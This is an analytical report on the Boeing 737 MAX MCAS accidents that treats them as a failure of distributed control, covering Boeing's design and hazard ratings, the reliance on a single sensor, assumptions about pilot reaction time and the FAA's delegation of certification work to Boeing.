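# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS accidents as a failure of distributed control

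## The aircraft, the MCAS software and the parties responsible for it

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. It entered passenger service in May 2017. Within two years, two had crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the nose gave a false reading. Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then repeatedly lowered the nose without any command from the pilots.

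Control over MCAS was distributed among several parties, and none directed the whole. Boeing designed the function. The FAA approved it, though Boeing employees did much of the approval work on the agency's behalf. Airlines trained the pilots, repair firms serviced the sensors, and the pilots had the switches that could disable it. After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the accidents had no single cause. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA. One party's staff wrote the report, and it reads in places like a prosecution, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews to work from.

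### Why Boeing re-engined a 1967 design

In December 2010 Boeing's European competitor Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing was dismissive at first. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011 that he did not expect to re-engine the 737, and that the right answer was probably a new small airplane towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering one since 2005.

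Boeing abandoned that plan in the spring. According to press reports cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. On 20 July it ordered 260 A320-family aircraft and pledged to buy 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

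In 2011, one industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion, while fitting new engines to the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion. An updated 737 would also reach customers sooner, and airlines that already flew 737s could move their pilots to it with little retraining. Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to "maintain a common flight deck philosophy" across the 737 fleet. By the time the FAA certified the MAX, 83 customers had ordered more than 3,600.

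A derivative also takes a different legal route. The FAA approves an aircraft design with a type certificate, and a new version of an approved design with an amended type certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer must show that the parts it has changed, and the parts those changes affect, meet current regulations, unless it qualifies for an exception. It need not reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that, as a result, some of the design rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in June 2012, and some from the years between.

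Whether this route made the aircraft less safe is disputed and can't be tested. After the crashes, a special committee of the US Department of Transportation asked a range of experts whether applying for a wholly new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer airplane, and each said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure leans toward the engineer's view. Its staff argue that working on a derivative led designers to think of MCAS as a small, separate addition. It seems safer to say only that a new airframe with taller landing gear could have carried large engines in a more convenient place and might never have needed MCAS.

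### The engines and the handling problem

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or aircraft. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon, since an aircraft in level flight can meet the air at a high angle if it is flying slowly or turning hard. A higher angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and lift drops sharply. This is called a stall. Pilots normally recover by pushing the nose down so that air flows smoothly over the wing again.

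The 737 stands low because in 1967 passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 Next Generation (NG), cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 28 inches on Boeing's 787. The MAX's new engines had larger fans and would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

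The 737 MAX's engines changed how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing's tests and analysis during preliminary design showed the engines and their casings pushing the nose up at a high angle of attack and a medium Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). At such angles the casings generate lift of their own, and because they sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, that lift tips the nose up further.

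Regulations require the control column to resist when a pilot pulls the nose up towards a stall. On the MAX this resistance weakened. The problem appeared in a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, in which the pilot tightens a fast turn and so raises the angle of attack. In its review after the accidents, the FAA (2020) found the problem in small areas of the flight envelope, near a stall and in hard manoeuvring, where airliners do not normally fly.

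Accounts differ on how serious a problem MCAS was meant to fix. The House staff describe aerodynamic instability and a risk of stalling, while the FAA mostly describes the feel of the controls. The FAA had its own conduct to defend, but its version fits the later evidence better. After the accidents, Boeing and the agency ran extensive stall tests to confirm that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with and without MCAS. On either account, the MAX could not be certified without a remedy for the light control column.

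Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing that help the airflow stay attached, but these did not solve the problem satisfactorily. Boeing then used software, though the NTSB records that it made aerodynamic changes as well. The software did what the vanes could not, and most of what it needed was already on board. The 737 NG had a speed trim system, which automatically moved part of the tail to keep the aircraft's speed stable in manual flight. MCAS was an extra set of instructions in the same system.

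### What MCAS did in normal flight

A 737 pilot controls pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, with two surfaces on the tail. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back edge of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer also tilts, but more slowly, and its angle is called the stabilizer trim. A pilot who has to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose level will adjust the trim until the pull is no longer needed. If the stabilizer moves far enough in the wrong direction, the elevators cannot counteract it.

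As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in this order:

1. A vane on the side of the nose turned with the airflow. The aircraft's electronics converted its position into an angle of attack and passed the figure to a flight control computer. The MAX had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. The computer checked that the autopilot was off, that the flaps were fully retracted, and that the angle of attack was above a threshold, which varied with Mach number.
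3. If so, it ordered the trim motor to tilt the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed the movement could reach 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds. At higher speed it was smaller, because the same movement has more effect.
4. The pilot, still pulling back, felt the column grow heavier.
5. When the angle of attack fell back below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.

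With a working sensor, this would happen rarely and end soon, but when the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the fifth step never happened. Boeing had also widened the conditions in which MCAS could act, most importantly in a 2016 redesign that extended it to low speeds.

Pilots could immediately stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabilizer with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued another nose-down command, starting from the stabilizer's current position. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each full 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer would be trimmed 3 degrees further nose-down after three rounds. The FAA found that several such commands could leave the aircraft so far out of trim that the crew could not hold it with the elevators alone.

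On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabilizer, and a pilot might expect the same on the MAX. Boeing suppressed this interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back.

A pilot could switch MCAS off by moving the two stabilizer trim cutout switches on the centre stand, which disconnected the trim motor. This also disabled the electric trim switches, so the crew had to turn a trim wheel by hand. The cutout switches were part of an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a command. Under that checklist, pilots were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the switches to cutout and trim manually. Extending the flaps also kept MCAS inactive, but only a pilot who knew its activation conditions could have extended them for that reason.

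### Who was responsible for what

As the applicant for certification, Boeing made the design decisions and had to show that the aircraft complied with the regulations. Keith Leverkuhn managed the MAX programme from 2013, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the design of MCAS. Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot from 2015, dealt with the FAA over what the pilots' manual should contain.

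Boeing and its suppliers also wrote the system safety assessments, which list how each system can fail and how the design keeps those failures acceptably rare. The assessments classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload, and its probability must be remote. The NTSB calls these ratings critical because they set the safety requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. An engineer who rates a failure too low therefore makes every later check on it less strict.

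The FAA's duty was to find that the design complied. It has relied on company employees for part of this work for more than 50 years, as regulators elsewhere do, because its staff is limited and manufacturers know their own products best. Since 2005 it has done so through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. During the MAX programme, the employees who made the findings were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when making findings. They were meant to handle familiar and low-risk designs so that government engineers could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office supervised the arrangement.

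A different part of the agency, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided through a Flight Standardization Board how much training pilots needed to move from one version of the 737 to another. Its staff could therefore set the right amount of training only if someone had told them what the software did.

Outside the United States, the duties follow from the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The United States was the State of Design for the MAX, so the FAA had to send other countries the safety information they needed and issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. Indonesia and Ethiopia were the States of Registry of the two aircraft that crashed, and each was responsible for the continued safety of the aircraft on its register. A State of Registry can ground an aircraft even if the FAA disagrees, but it depends heavily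 on the FAA and the manufacturer for information about how the aircraft works.

Airlines maintained the aircraft, trained the crews and handled the faults crews reported. Specialist firms repaired and calibrated parts such as angle of attack sensors, following the component manufacturer's manual. These firms had no part in deciding which systems would use the sensors' readings.

The design ultimately relied on the pilots. US regulations accept certain failures of an automatic control system if the crew can counter them without exceptional skill or strength. The aircraft's approval therefore depended partly on a prediction about how pilots would behave.

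### What it takes to control an automated function

A party controls an automated function only if it knows what the function does, has the power to change or stop it, and has the time and skill to do so. Philosophers have developed fuller theories of meaningful human control, but these conditions are enough to examine most of what happened to the MAX.

A person can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A Boeing engineer could understand MCAS thoroughly and rewrite it over several months, but could do nothing for a crew in the air. A pilot could cut its power in a second or two, but first had to work out that the stabilizer was the problem while other alarms were going off and the control column was getting heavier. An FAA manager had years in which to refuse to certify the aircraft, but that power was little use against a hazard nobody had explained. A chart of formal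 duties would show that all of them had some authority over MCAS, but not which of them could have used it.

### The accidents and the grounding

- **29 October 2018.** Lion Air flight 610, from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, and an Indonesian diver died during the recovery work.
- **7 November 2018.** The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that required crews to follow a revised runaway stabilizer procedure under certain conditions. The MAX kept flying.
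- **10 March 2019.** Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died.
- **13 March 2019.** The FAA prohibited flights of the 737 MAX, after satellite data and wreckage had pointed to a link between the two accidents. Within days of the second crash the worldwide fleet was on the ground.

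## How Boeing designed MCAS and rated its failures

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, which airline pilots have almost no reason to fly. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer about four times as far. Its engineers repeated some of their safety work after the change but kept the same severity ratings. They also still assumed that a pilot would quickly recognise and correct anything MCAS did wrong.

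### From high-speed turns to low-speed stalls

The first version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the extra load on an aircraft and its occupants in a tight turn) were high. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

The G-force condition also gave some protection against a bad sensor. An aircraft climbing steadily after takeoff experiences little extra G-force, so a false angle of attack reading alone would probably not have activated this version.

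Boeing first flew the MAX in January 2016, and its test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March, engineers presented a solution to the programme's leaders in Everett, Washington. Leverkuhn, the programme manager, approved it that day, and Teal, the chief project engineer, later told House staff that he had authorised it too.

After the redesign, a high angle of attack was enough to activate MCAS in manual flight with the flaps up. A Boeing system description from August 2016, printed in a hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019), gives the working range as Mach 0.2 to 0.84. MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, the rate the autopilot used with the flaps down. It could act again after a five-second pause if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high.

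The longer travel made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds, before most pilots would have reacted, so a slow reaction would mean a longer dive to recover from but no extra stabilizer movement. Moving 2.5 degrees takes 9.3 seconds. A pilot who stopped the movement after four seconds would have about 1.1 degrees to undo, and one who took ten seconds would have to undo all 2.5.

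Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether nobody had dealt with the consequences of adapting software designed for one situation to another partly because of poor communication.

Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. House staff report that the tanker's version used at least two angle of attack sensors and had only limited power to lower the nose. It moved the stabilizer once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing could not simply have copied that column cutoff to the MAX, where MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. There seems to have been no technical obstacle to using two sensors, since the MAX already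 had a second one and Boeing connected MCAS to it after the accidents.

### How Boeing rated a false activation

Boeing judged the danger of an MCAS fault in a functional hazard assessment, the part of the safety assessment that deals with what happens when a function fails. The method works roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the ways in which the function can fail, such as doing nothing when it should act, or acting when it should not.
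2. They rate the severity of each failure, often after pilots have tried it in a simulator.
3. The rating sets how rare the failure must be. A major failure must be remote, a hazardous one extremely remote and a catastrophic one extremely improbable. By the usual convention, these terms mean at most about one occurrence in 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion flight hours.
4. The rating also sets how thoroughly the engineers must trace the possible causes.
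5. The company shows that the equipment meets the target.

Boeing's records and the NTSB's review of them contain the following judgements about MCAS.

| Failure | Boeing's judgement |
|---|---|
| MCAS fails to act when it should | Minor if a warning tells the crew, major if not (2014 email) |
| MCAS moves the stabilizer to its limit without cause, in normal flight | Major |
| The stabilizer runs without command in a wind-up turn and the pilot reacts in about four seconds | Hazardous |
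| The same, but the pilot takes more than ten seconds | Catastrophic |
| MCAS activates without cause several times | No worse than one activation |

The major rating mattered most, because it covered normal flight and the kind of activation that occurred in both accidents. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the redesigned system in a motion simulator and that the ratings stayed the same. AirlineRatings, reporting on the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, says Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on that point, and neither describes a test of repeated activations.

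Boeing also didn't keep its safety analysis up to date as the design changed. In December 2018 the company reviewed its work on MCAS and found that a hazard table in the stabilizer safety analysis still gave the preliminary limits on what MCAS could do. The committee published this review in its hearing record. Indonesia's investigators also wrote that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified, as the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Anyone who relied on the old figures would have underestimated how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

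### The single sensor

MCAS used one angle of attack vane at a time, switching between the two from flight to flight. House staff note that Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate a false activation as severe enough to require a second sensor.

Whether MCAS could rely on a single vane depended on how Boeing rated a false activation. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a vane gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. If a false activation is major, the limit is one in 100,000 hours, and the vane fails a tenth as often as allowed. If it is hazardous, the limit is one in 10 million hours, so the same vane fails ten times too often and the design needs a second vane or some other check. If it is catastrophic, a single vane is unacceptable at any failure rate, because one failed part must not be able to cause a catastrophe. House staff quote FAA guidance to this effect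 from a circular on smaller aircraft, but the principle also applies to airliners.

Vanes do fail in service. They stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. House staff cite a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Neither count includes hours flown, so they cannot give a failure rate, but they show that faulty vanes were an ordinary occurrence.

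The rating also affected how much analysis Boeing had to do. In findings reproduced by AirInsight, Indonesia's investigators noted that two kinds of analysis were required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each part that might fail and works out what would follow. A fault tree starts with a dangerous event and works back to its causes. Boeing had a fault tree for a runaway stabilizer, which it used for the hazardous rating. According to Boeing's 2018 review, the safety analysis had taken the probability from the wrong place in the tree, but the corrected figure still complied.

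The failure that caused the accidents was a false reading from one vane. The same review says that engineers had listed this failure for assessment but did not analyse it because they thought other cases covered it. The reviewers named a different case that should have covered it, in which one vane stops working and the other then gives a false reading. Boeing had considered this combination extremely improbable and had not tried it in a simulator. But a single false reading from whichever vane MCAS was using was enough to trigger it. Boeing completed this analysis before the redesign and did not revisit it during certification.

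### The four-second pilot

Boeing assumed that a pilot would treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer and stop it within about four seconds, a figure that came from FAA guidance. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) gives three seconds. The figures may differ because only one includes the time it takes to notice the problem.

Boeing told the NTSB it had also assumed that pilots would easily recognise a movement they had not commanded, and could counter it with the normal controls and without exceptional skill or strength. It assumed that if the column became heavy, they would immediately trim the force away, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions about flight controls on all its models.

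The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies to support the FAA's reaction times and found none. It noted that in real accidents pilots could take significantly longer.

In 2012, two of Boeing's own pilots dealt with a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn in a simulator. One, helped by teamwork, recognised it and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result catastrophic, because it was then too late to stop the aircraft from flying too fast. On 1 November, an engineer asked two test pilots whether Boeing should leave the rating at hazardous, relying on pilots' training and knowledge of MCAS, or raise it to catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would react too slowly.

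Boeing kept the rating at hazardous. Between July 2015 and June 2018, it issued six versions of an internal MCAS requirements document, each of which repeated the ten-second result while describing a four-second reaction time as typical. The requirements also stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents, but House staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result.

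A test with two pilots cannot show how often airline crews would react too slowly, and a runaway is probably harder to handle in a steep, fast turn than in a climb after takeoff. In other ways the test was easier. The pilots probably did not face the false alarms that a bad vane would have set off. The engineer's question also assumed that pilots would know about MCAS, but Boeing later removed it from their manual.

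### What the simulator tests left out

For the hazard assessment, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column took more force to hold and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

But the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. A falsely high angle of attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also makes the airspeed and altitude readings wrong on one side of the cockpit, which triggers warnings that the two sides disagree. An ordinary runaway stabilizer does not produce all these alarms.

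In its September 2019 report, the NTSB examined three flights on which MCAS acted on a false reading: the two that crashed and the Lion Air flight before the first crash. The stick shaker and both disagreement warnings activated on all three. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. Research it cited suggests that competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right action. Pilots may also struggle to decide which checklist to start with.

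The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the relevant MAX assessments with all possible alerts included, and other manufacturers of US-certified airliners to do the same. Two recommendations called for cockpit systems that make clear which action comes first. The other three asked the FAA to alert regulators abroad, develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

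### The questions engineers asked in 2015 and 2016

Boeing's engineers raised both weaknesses that later proved fatal. On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether something checked the reading. Nothing compared the reading with the other vane's, and Boeing did not add a comparison before the accidents.

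On 13 June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. The same engineer saw from the flight data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended that Boeing look into it. House staff traced what followed through the company's emails:

- **15 June.** An engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". This may have been true of a sensor that the computer recognised as broken, but it was not true of the false readings on the accident flights.
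- **16 to 20 June.** Another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a matter of safety or of certification. A colleague did not think it was safety, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might end up with the stabilizer badly out of trim.
- **22 June.** A meeting decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would not interfere in the manoeuvre the pilot had flown. The participants also discussed a falsely high reading. They reasoned that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would be reacting too and that "MCAS is small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests.

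The email of 20 June described what would later happen on the accident flights, but as a minor exception. The reasoning at the meeting was worse, because the participants knew that a bad reading would set off the stick shaker at the same time as MCAS and took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later identified that combination as one reason the problem was hard for pilots.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one. This is right if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next begins, but otherwise the unreversed parts add up. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses *r* degrees of that. At the end of the *n*th activation, the stabilizer is (*n* − 1)(2.5 − *r*) + 2.5 degrees from where it started.

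House staff cited a simulator test by Indonesia's investigators in which the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did nothing to counter. Two such activations would add up to 5 degrees.

| Pilot reverses, each time | Left over, each time | Total reaches 5 degrees during | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 2.5 degrees | 2nd activation | 24 seconds |
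| 1.5 degrees | 1 degree | 4th activation | 50 seconds |
| 2 degrees | 0.5 degrees | 6th activation | 81 seconds |
| 2.5 degrees | None | Never | – |

These times include the five-second pauses but not the time the pilot spends trimming. The 5-degree mark is a rough guide, because the force on the column also depends on speed. A pilot who reversed four-fifths of each movement would reach 5 degrees on the sixth activation. Under the first version's limit of 0.6 degrees, a pilot who made no corrections would have reached it on the ninth.

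John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would trim out what MCAS did. The company's 2018 review found the reasoning about repeated activations only in an email summarising the meeting of 22 June, and not in the formal certification documents.

### What the chief project engineer knew

In a May 2020 interview, Teal confirmed to House staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had learned of the ten-second simulator result only while preparing for the interview. Leverkuhn had not known about that result either.

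Teal was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported directly to him. They reported to the heads of their own disciplines. As he put it, "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

The emails of June 2016 came too late to affect Teal's decision in March, but by March the question about the single sensor was three months old and the simulator result more than three years old. He could have rejected the redesign, but he lacked the information that would have given him a reason to. A chief engineer can't know every detail of an airliner, but how many sensors MCAS used and whether it could activate repeatedly were basic facts about software that could put the aircraft into a dive.

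### Cost, schedule and Boeing's defence

Boeing had good commercial reasons to keep MCAS from attracting attention. One of its main goals was for pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training, which is given by computer or lecture, without a flight simulator. On 4 May 2013, Teal listed this goal among the programme's open risks. One of his concerns was an autopilot change that adding MCAS had required.

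Later that month, Boeing's compliance database recorded a suggestion to drop the name MCAS, with the comment that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." Employees kept the name for internal use but agreed to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, to avoid more certification work and training. An authorized representative accepted the plan. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly used the name MCAS with regulators and described the software as new.

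Boeing also dropped a cockpit light, included in a November 2012 design memo, that would have shown when MCAS failed to activate. The company decided that the existing speed trim warning light was enough. The separate light would have told pilots that MCAS existed, but it probably would not have lit up on the accident flights, because the problem there was that MCAS did activate.

The schedule was tight as well. Boeing gave Teal restricted shares after the first flight in January 2016, partly for helping to keep the programme on time. Comparing the two vanes would have required new software and tests, and perhaps a new warning for pilots to learn about. Boeing therefore had a motive to leave the design unchanged, but this does not show that anyone rejected a second sensor to save time or money. Judging by the emails from 2016, the engineers more likely thought the danger was small.

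Boeing's defence is that it followed the rules and normal industry practice. Its 2018 review found that its work on MCAS had not violated any process. The company told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activations and concluded that crews could manage them with well-understood techniques. Teal told House staff that the certification process had shown the aircraft was safe.

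Much of this is true. The NTSB agrees that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and the FAA was as responsible as Boeing for the lack of research behind the reaction times. But the guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a correct response partly because they were supposed to show that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors, and Boeing had not examined the warnings that a faulty vane sets off. Boeing also had evidence against the standard assumption, which weakens its defence. It was still repeating the ten-second result in its MCAS requirements in June 2018, less than five months before the Lion Air crash.

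## How certification was divided between the FAA and Boeing

By November 2016, four months before it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the programme's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Two of the plans covered MCAS. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two system safety assessments that dealt with MCAS, but later delegated that to Boeing too. Boeing employees therefore judged whether Boeing's assumptions about MCAS met the rules, and the FAA engineers who supervised them did not fully understand the software.

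### How delegation worked

A certification plan covers one part or system of the aircraft. It lists the regulations that apply and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. On the MAX, the work went roughly as follows:

1. Boeing proposed the regulations that the changed parts would have to meet, and the FAA negotiated over the list before accepting it.
2. Boeing wrote the certification plans. The FAA decided which ones to keep, depending on how critical the regulations were, how earlier 737s had performed and how far it trusted Boeing's specialists.
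3. Boeing's engineers carried out the tests and analyses and wrote them up.
4. If the FAA had kept the plan, a government engineer decided whether the design complied. If it had delegated the plan, an authorized representative at Boeing decided on its behalf.
5. The FAA issued the amended type certificate.

Only the FAA can grant an exemption, set special conditions for an unusual feature or approve a new way of showing compliance. It often handles these questions in an issue paper, which records its position and the manufacturer's until they agree. This process protects against novel hazards only if someone recognizes that a feature is novel.

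Boeing had far more people for this work than the FAA. In January 2020, when the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process published its *Official Report of the Special Committee*, Boeing had 1,399 authorized representatives, 1,004 of them in engineering. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, 24 were engineers, only six of them senior, and the office had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The office had to check the work the FAA had kept and audit the work it had delegated. These figures slightly overstate the gap, because the FAA could call on test pilots and specialists from other offices.

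Boeing's procedures also made it awkward for authorized representatives to talk to the FAA. They had to try to settle questions within Boeing's ODA first. They could contact an FAA engineer directly with technical questions about a documented FAA method, but then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. The engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure was an authorized representative, and could raise the question with a Boeing colleague far more easily than with the FAA.

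### How the FAA's share shrank

| Stage | Plans | Kept by the FAA | Delegated to Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | 93 | 58 (62%) | 35 (38%) |
| November 2016 | 91 | 12 (13%) | 79 (87%) |

The first row gives the Special Committee's count, and its total differs slightly from the later one. By 2016, the FAA had delegated plans including those for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which contained MCAS, as Fierce Sensors reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

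The Special Committee considered this shift normal. In a large project, the FAA usually delegates more as it gets to know the design, and its internal order states that its direct involvement adds less once the agency trusts the company's representatives. The FAA also initially kept 67 of the 129 flight test plans for itself.

The FAA's familiarity with a design is a good reason to delegate its certification to Boeing only if the design then stays the same. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the extension. An FAA engineer who felt comfortable with the flight controls because of those documents was therefore judging the earlier version of MCAS.

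It is unclear exactly when the FAA delegated approval of the flight controls to Boeing. The Special Committee wrote both that the agency kept approval of them, including MCAS, through the end of certification and that it delegated the task after several years of review. The second statement agrees with the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that the FAA first kept and then delegated responsibility for the MCAS safety documents. The panel also noted that the FAA had let Boeing itself accept some certification plans, which outline what the company has to prove. This did not appear to be common practice with other companies.

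The FAA focused its own effort on what looked riskier, such as the larger engines and the altered landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. This was sensible given the information it had, since these were the largest physical changes to the aircraft.

### What the Changed Product Rule left out

The Changed Product Rule lets a manufacturer meet an older regulation if the change is not significant, the area is not affected, or meeting the newer regulation would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX had exceptions of some kind to about 40 regulations.

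The rule required engineers to examine the parts of the aircraft that a change affected, but not the existing parts that the change relied on. Boeing had not altered the angle of attack sensors, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so they counted as unaffected. But MCAS made them much more important, because a bad reading could now move the stabilizer as well as set off the false warnings possible on the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", and gave these sensors as its example.

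The FAA's guidance on which changes were big enough to require a new type certificate dealt mostly with large structural alterations. It did not treat new software, or a change in what the crew had to do, as substantial. Boeing listed 12 significant changes to the aircraft, including the engines, a longer nose gear strut, new winglets and a reshaped tailcone. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

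The panel found that both Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, and that nobody at the FAA doubted that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. But the rule's designers had intended engineers to start with the whole aircraft and assume that a change affected all of it unless they could show otherwise. Boeing presented each change separately, regulation by regulation. Several of its failure analyses covered only the subsystem, not how a fault would affect the aircraft and its crew together.

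#### The exception for cockpit alerts

Under one of the exceptions, the MAX did not have to meet parts of the current regulation on crew alerting. Other modern Boeing airliners have a central display that gathers alerts and ranks them by urgency, but the FAA let the MAX keep the 737's older arrangement of separate lights and messages.

The certificate did not make clear which parts of the rule on alerts applied, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review had to work this out. Its list of applicable parts omits the paragraph requiring designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. In both accidents, the crew faced several alerts caused by one bad sensor.

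A modern alerting system might have helped the pilots decide what to deal with first. It probably would not have told them that the stabilizer was the main danger, because the MAX could not detect a false MCAS activation. The exception therefore seems to have made the emergency more confusing but not to have caused it.

A second regulation, which might have mattered more, requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely use cockpit equipment, both on its own and in combination with other equipment. The certificate implied that this requirement had been applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to it, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. The system had no switch or display of its own, so it may not have looked like equipment for pilots to use, even though its safety case relied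 on pilots to correct it.

### The 2013 decision about the name

An internal Boeing email of 7 June 2013 records the decision to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim. An authorized representative, whose role was to act for the FAA, agreed to this description, which was meant to reduce how much the FAA would examine. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats this as one of its main examples of a conflict of interest.

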